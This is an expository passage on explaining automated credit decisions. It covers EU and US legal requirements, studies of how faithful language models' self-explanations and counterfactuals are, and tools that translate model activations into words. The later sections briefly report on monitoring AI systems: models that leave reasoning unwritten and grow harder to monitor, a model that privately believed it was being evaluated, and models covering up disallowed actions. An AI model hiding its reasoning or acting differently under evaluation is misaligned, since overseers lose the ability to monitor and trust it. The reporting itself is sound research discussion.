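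One remedy is to let applicants test their own plans. If participants could ask whether a particular two-semester plan would succeed, they wouldn't have to choose between following the advice and guessing. Upadhyay and colleagues describe GAM Coach, which comes close to this. People tell the tool which changes are difficult for them, and it generates new counterfactuals. Its users preferred the personalised plans to the default ones. Companies may refuse to offer such tools, because enough answers would let outsiders reconstruct the model or find superficial ways to pass. The internship experiments had the same restriction, so participants never received enough information to check every plan.

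### What European law requires

A company's choice of explanation also depends on the law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means.

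A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit and told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

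The ruling supports using counterfactuals but doesn't require them. The Court said the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This partly supports Wachter and colleagues' 2017 argument that counterfactuals could satisfy the GDPR. But the Court also said people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The nearest counterfactual names only the features that would change, so E would learn about income but not about length of employment. A lender would be more likely to meet this requirement if it also listed the other features it had used.

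According to the Court, the right exists mainly so that people can give their point of view and contest the decision. Someone who wants to argue that a decision was wrong needs to know what counted against them, and a list of reasons may show this better than advice on what to change.

A company can't avoid the duty to explain a decision just by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. A credit agency may still have this duty when another company makes the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

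Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it could matter most when a person makes the final decision with a model's help. "Main elements" seems closer to reason codes than to a counterfactual, although a lender could provide both.

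This right formally applies already, although the date on which applicants can use it is less clear than it looks. *Article 86*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but didn't change this date. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions.

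But the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are in the high-risk category, as the trade body Leaseurope notes, and the rules for these systems start only on 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk, so Article 86 does not apply. Even after that date, the amended Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A refused applicant may therefore have to rely on the GDPR for some time.

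### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires lenders to give their principal reasons for refusing credit, and these explanations are closer to reason codes. Barocas and colleagues explain that lenders usually give no more than four reasons, but they must be specific and can't leave out a principal reason. Typical examples are "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "length of employment".

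The official interpretation of the rules doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can list "length of residence" on a notice without saying that it was too short. Most applicants would need more than this to plan their next attempt, even though the law's drafters hoped the reasons would teach people where their credit was deficient.

The interpretation suggests two ways to find the principal reasons, and they can give different results. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. The other compares them with the average among all applicants. Applicant E has 4 points for income and 3 for length of employment. Suppose the averages are as follows:

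| | Income | Length of employment | E's largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 6 | 2 | income |
| All applicants | 4.5 | 5 | length of employment |

A lender could therefore give E either income or length of employment as the main reason. Citing income might encourage E to change jobs, while citing length of employment would suggest staying. Barocas and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether lenders use either method.

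Both methods also differ from the reason codes in the internship experiments, which ranked skills by their weight in the model. A US credit notice based on either method lists the applicant's largest shortfalls, which aren't necessarily the features that would help most if improved. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence of how useful US credit notices are.

Barocas and colleagues described these rules in 2019, and a 2026 account by Shanklin and colleagues is consistent. A counterfactual alone may not satisfy the rules, because a lender looking for the easiest change could leave out a factor that weighed heavily against the applicant but was hard or impossible to change. A lender can add a counterfactual to the notice to help people reapply, but it must still give the principal reasons.

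## Does the separation hold when a language model explains itself?

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a large language model that reads each application as text and answers "approve" or "refuse". A loan officer can now get any type of explanation by asking for it, such as the words that mattered most or the smallest edit that would have changed the answer. The model's reply is a self-explanation, a language model's own account of why it gave an output.

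Users can ask a language model for a different type of explanation in one sentence, without changing the model, which resembles the flexibility that Ribeiro and colleagues wanted in 2016. But LIME gets its numbers by running the model on altered copies of an application, so the numbers depend on what the model does. A self-explanation is just more text from the same model, usually produced without running any altered copies. If the model writes that it would have approved applicant A with a clean repayment history, this may be true, or it may only be what people typically write in refusal letters. TalkToModel avoids this problem because its language model doesn't compute the explanations itself.

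### Checking an explanation against the model

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, were the first to compare explanation types in this setting. They used a self-consistency check, which turns an explanation into an altered text and tests the model on it. For a film review that the model has classified as positive, it works like this:

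1. Ask the model for one type of explanation.
2. Use the explanation to produce an altered review.
3. Start a new conversation and ask the model to classify the altered review.
4. Check whether the answer is the one it should be if the explanation is right.

| Type | What the model has to do | Altered review | Passes if the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | list the words without which nobody could tell the sentiment | a program blanks out the listed words | "unknown" |
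| Redaction | blank out those words itself | the model's own version | "unknown" |
| Counterfactual | make the review negative with as few edits as possible | the edited review | "negative" |

The new conversation is necessary because a model might otherwise answer "negative" only because someone had just asked it for a negative review. In one example, Llama 2 rejected a biology graduate for a senior software job. When the researchers asked for an edit of at most five words that would change the answer, the model replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. It accepted the edited résumé in a new conversation, so the explanation passed.

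A model could pass the check without explaining anything, by redacting the whole review or writing a completely different one, though Madsen and colleagues didn't see any model redact everything.

A true explanation can also fail the check. "No clean history" is a sufficient reason to refuse applicant B, but a model that follows the lender's rule should still refuse B if a program blanks out the history. The explanation would then fail because the attribution check, like the comprehensiveness measure, tests whether the answer depends on the listed facts, not whether they guarantee it.

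Madsen and colleagues tested five open models: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful type of explanation for Llama 2, attributions for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon.

Reliability also depended on the task. The larger Llama 2 gave reliable counterfactuals only for film reviews, and reliable attributions only for two other tasks, judging whether one passage follows from another and answering simple questions about where somebody is. Rewording the prompts made little difference, so a better-phrased request probably wouldn't have helped. The researchers also excluded all texts that the models had misclassified, so the results don't cover explanations of mistakes, which are often the ones a developer wants.

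A lender therefore can't pick one explanation type and expect it to be faithful for every language model. It could ask for several types each time and discard any that fail the faithfulness check, which would take only a few extra queries. Ranking the types by their pass rates is harder to justify, because a counterfactual has to reverse the answer, while a redaction only has to leave the answer undecided.

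### Training models to explain themselves

Could training make self-explanations more faithful? Nobody knows the true explanation of a language model's answer, so there are no correct examples to train on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used examples that were merely likely to be faithful. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far this lowered the probability of the model's answer. They then turned the most influential word into a training example for each type. If the model classified "I hate waking up early" as negative because of "hate", the attribution was "hate", the redaction was the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the counterfactual was "I love waking up early". The models were two sizes of Tulu-2, which is based on Llama 2. These are the shares of explanations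 that passed the check for the larger one, with 13 billion parameters, on the sentiment of short messages:

| Explanation type | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redaction | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training improved 15 of the 18 scores across both models, three tasks and three types of explanation. Training on the right answers to the classification tasks, without explanations, gave little or no improvement in most cases.

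The scores are still low, partly because the explanations could use only one word. For the larger model, blanking out the most influential word changed the answer for only about 30% of a sample of the training messages. That is roughly the limit for a one-word explanation, so 25.5% isn't far from it. When the models could list any number of words, the larger one's attributions improved from 23.4% to 43.5%.

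Doi and colleagues report that the gains also carried over between types of explanation. A model that had learned only to list influential words got better at deleting or replacing them to change its answer. They suggest that training may improve a general ability to give faithful explanations. A simpler possibility is that all three sets of examples teach the model to find the most influential word, which it can then list, blank out or replace. That skill would be useful, but it might not help with an explanation that depends on how several facts combine, as in the lender's rule.

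Training also partly undoes the separation because it changes the model. The models' accuracy on the classification tasks hardly changed, but a lender would still have to test the new model before using it. The training examples came from an outside method that blanks out words and measures the effect on the output, so a lender with access to the model's probabilities could use that method directly, without changing the model.

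### Edits that go too far or not far enough

A counterfactual can pass the self-consistency check however large the edit is. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore measured the size as well. They gave seven language models simple prediction tasks, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earned more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could get the model's answer to all of them and find the nearest real counterfactual. They then calculated

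excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x is the original input, x′ is the model's counterfactual and x* is the nearest input that gets the other answer. An excess of 0 means that the model found a smallest possible change, and 1 is the distance from one extreme of the data to the other.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest model tested. When simply asked for a counterfactual, it always gave one that changed its answer, but the average excess was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to change a house's details so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data in 46% of cases. o3 would have predicted the higher price for that house, but this shows almost nothing about where its prediction changes.

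The researchers also asked the models for the smallest edit that would change the answer. Only about 40% of o3's edits then changed it, although those that did were very close to the minimum. Across all seven models, the share of edits that worked on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any task.

Applicant E earns $40,000 and would have been approved with an income of $50,000. A language model could truthfully tell E that $500,000 would have been enough, but this would be useless. Telling E that $45,000 would have been enough would be worse, because it sounds reasonable but is false, and E might act on it.

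Mayne and colleagues tested whether poor arithmetic or inconsistent answers caused the problem. Arithmetic wasn't the cause, at least for o3, which correctly picked the nearest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials. Inconsistent answers couldn't explain it either. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91.4% of the edits that had failed to change its answer failed with every wording.

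The models may be bad at predicting their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its counterfactuals and found none in which it explicitly tried to predict its own answer. It often treated the classifier as a different system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the share of edits that worked only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

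A short search could repair many of these counterfactuals. If the lender knows that the model refuses an income of $40,000 and approves one of $500,000, it can test the income halfway between them, then keep halving the gap between a refused income and an approved one. Nine queries would locate a change in the answer to within $1,000. The language model's first suggestion would then only start the search, and the explanation would be based on the model's actual decisions.

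### Larger models and more human edits

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews and judged whether one statement follows from another, then edited the text to reverse their own answers. Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the answer. These are the averages over three ways of prompting:

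| Models and task | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, film reviews | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, film reviews | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3, statements | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, statements | 51.4% | 93.6% |

The trend can't continue for long, because a flip rate can't exceed 100%. On film reviews, Llama 3 did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 70 billion.

These models were also supposed to make minimal edits, yet the large ones usually succeeded, unlike most of those Mayne and colleagues tested. Text may be easier to edit than numbers. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" probably takes a review well past the decision boundary, while adding two years to somebody's age may not be enough to cross it. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked, so the successful edits may have been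 larger than necessary.

One prompting method asked the model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. In 15 of 20 comparisons, this method produced the edits that best matched the passages people had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that asking for a rationale first makes edits look more human but less faithful. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. On average, the edits changed the model's answer 63% of the time with a rationale first and 62% with a plain request. The only higher average was 65%, when the model's original answer was still in the conversation.

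The rationale did reduce faithfulness for the larger Qwen models. Those with 14 billion parameters or more had a lower flip rate with the rationale than with a plain request in all six comparisons, and the largest model's rate fell from 94.0% to 82.9% on film reviews. So a lender shouldn't assume that mentioning the reasons a person would give makes an explanation more faithful.

### Predicting the model from its own account

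An explanation might help people predict a model's behavior even if it doesn't accurately describe the model's computation. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The volunteers saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations were either step-by-step reasoning or a justification written after the answer, so the experiment doesn't compare attributions with counterfactuals.

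| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The volunteers became much more confident but hardly more accurate, and part of the small gain in accuracy may come from seeing the questions a second time. They did worst when the new question reversed an assumption in the original, with 36% correct without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from guessing. In these cases the explanation often didn't cover the condition that had changed. Explanations could also mislead volunteers, as when one compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would consider police officers' work dangerous.

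Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. These gains are weak evidence about people, because the language models' predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, and two people guessing yes or no at random would agree half the time. The language models could also give no answer, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often.

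### How old the tested models are

None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026.

| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral |
| Doi and colleagues | Tulu-2 |
| Mayne and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3.3, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 |
| Hong and Roth | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 |

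The newest models here, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from spring 2025. Newer ones may well produce better counterfactuals, since larger models did in the 2026 study. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general capability and how well it explained itself.

Newer models may also leave more out of what they write. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence is about the reasoning a model writes as it works, not the explanations a user asks for afterwards, but either may omit what determined the answer.

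### Translating the model's internal activity

The alternative is to keep the explainer separate from the model's own account, as already happens in methods such as contrastive attribution, which computes why a language model chose one word over another. Newer tools translate a model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text) into words.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic explains that researchers can't check the description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes, but they can measure how much of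 the activation the description preserves.

This ties the description to the model's internal state, a tie that ordinary self-explanations lack. The tie is loose because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. In principle, the two copies could learn to use wording that helps with reconstruction but misleads a human reader. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions did become more informative during training.

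Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods, which seems wise given how indirect the training is.

Other tools give different kinds of information. *LatentQA* trains a separate language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, so a user can again choose what to ask. The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*.

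According to Lindsey, the concern that models will write down less of their reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Investigations of unwanted behaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions, also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

But a description of an activation gives different information from an attribution or a counterfactual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their method could reveal a user's gender when the model had inferred it from context. If the lender found such an inference when processing a loan application, it would know that the model had inferred the applicant's gender, but not whether gender affected the decision. To find out, the lender could change the details that reveal the applicant's gender and run the model again. An outsider who can only submit applications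 could also run this test, because it doesn't require access to the activations.
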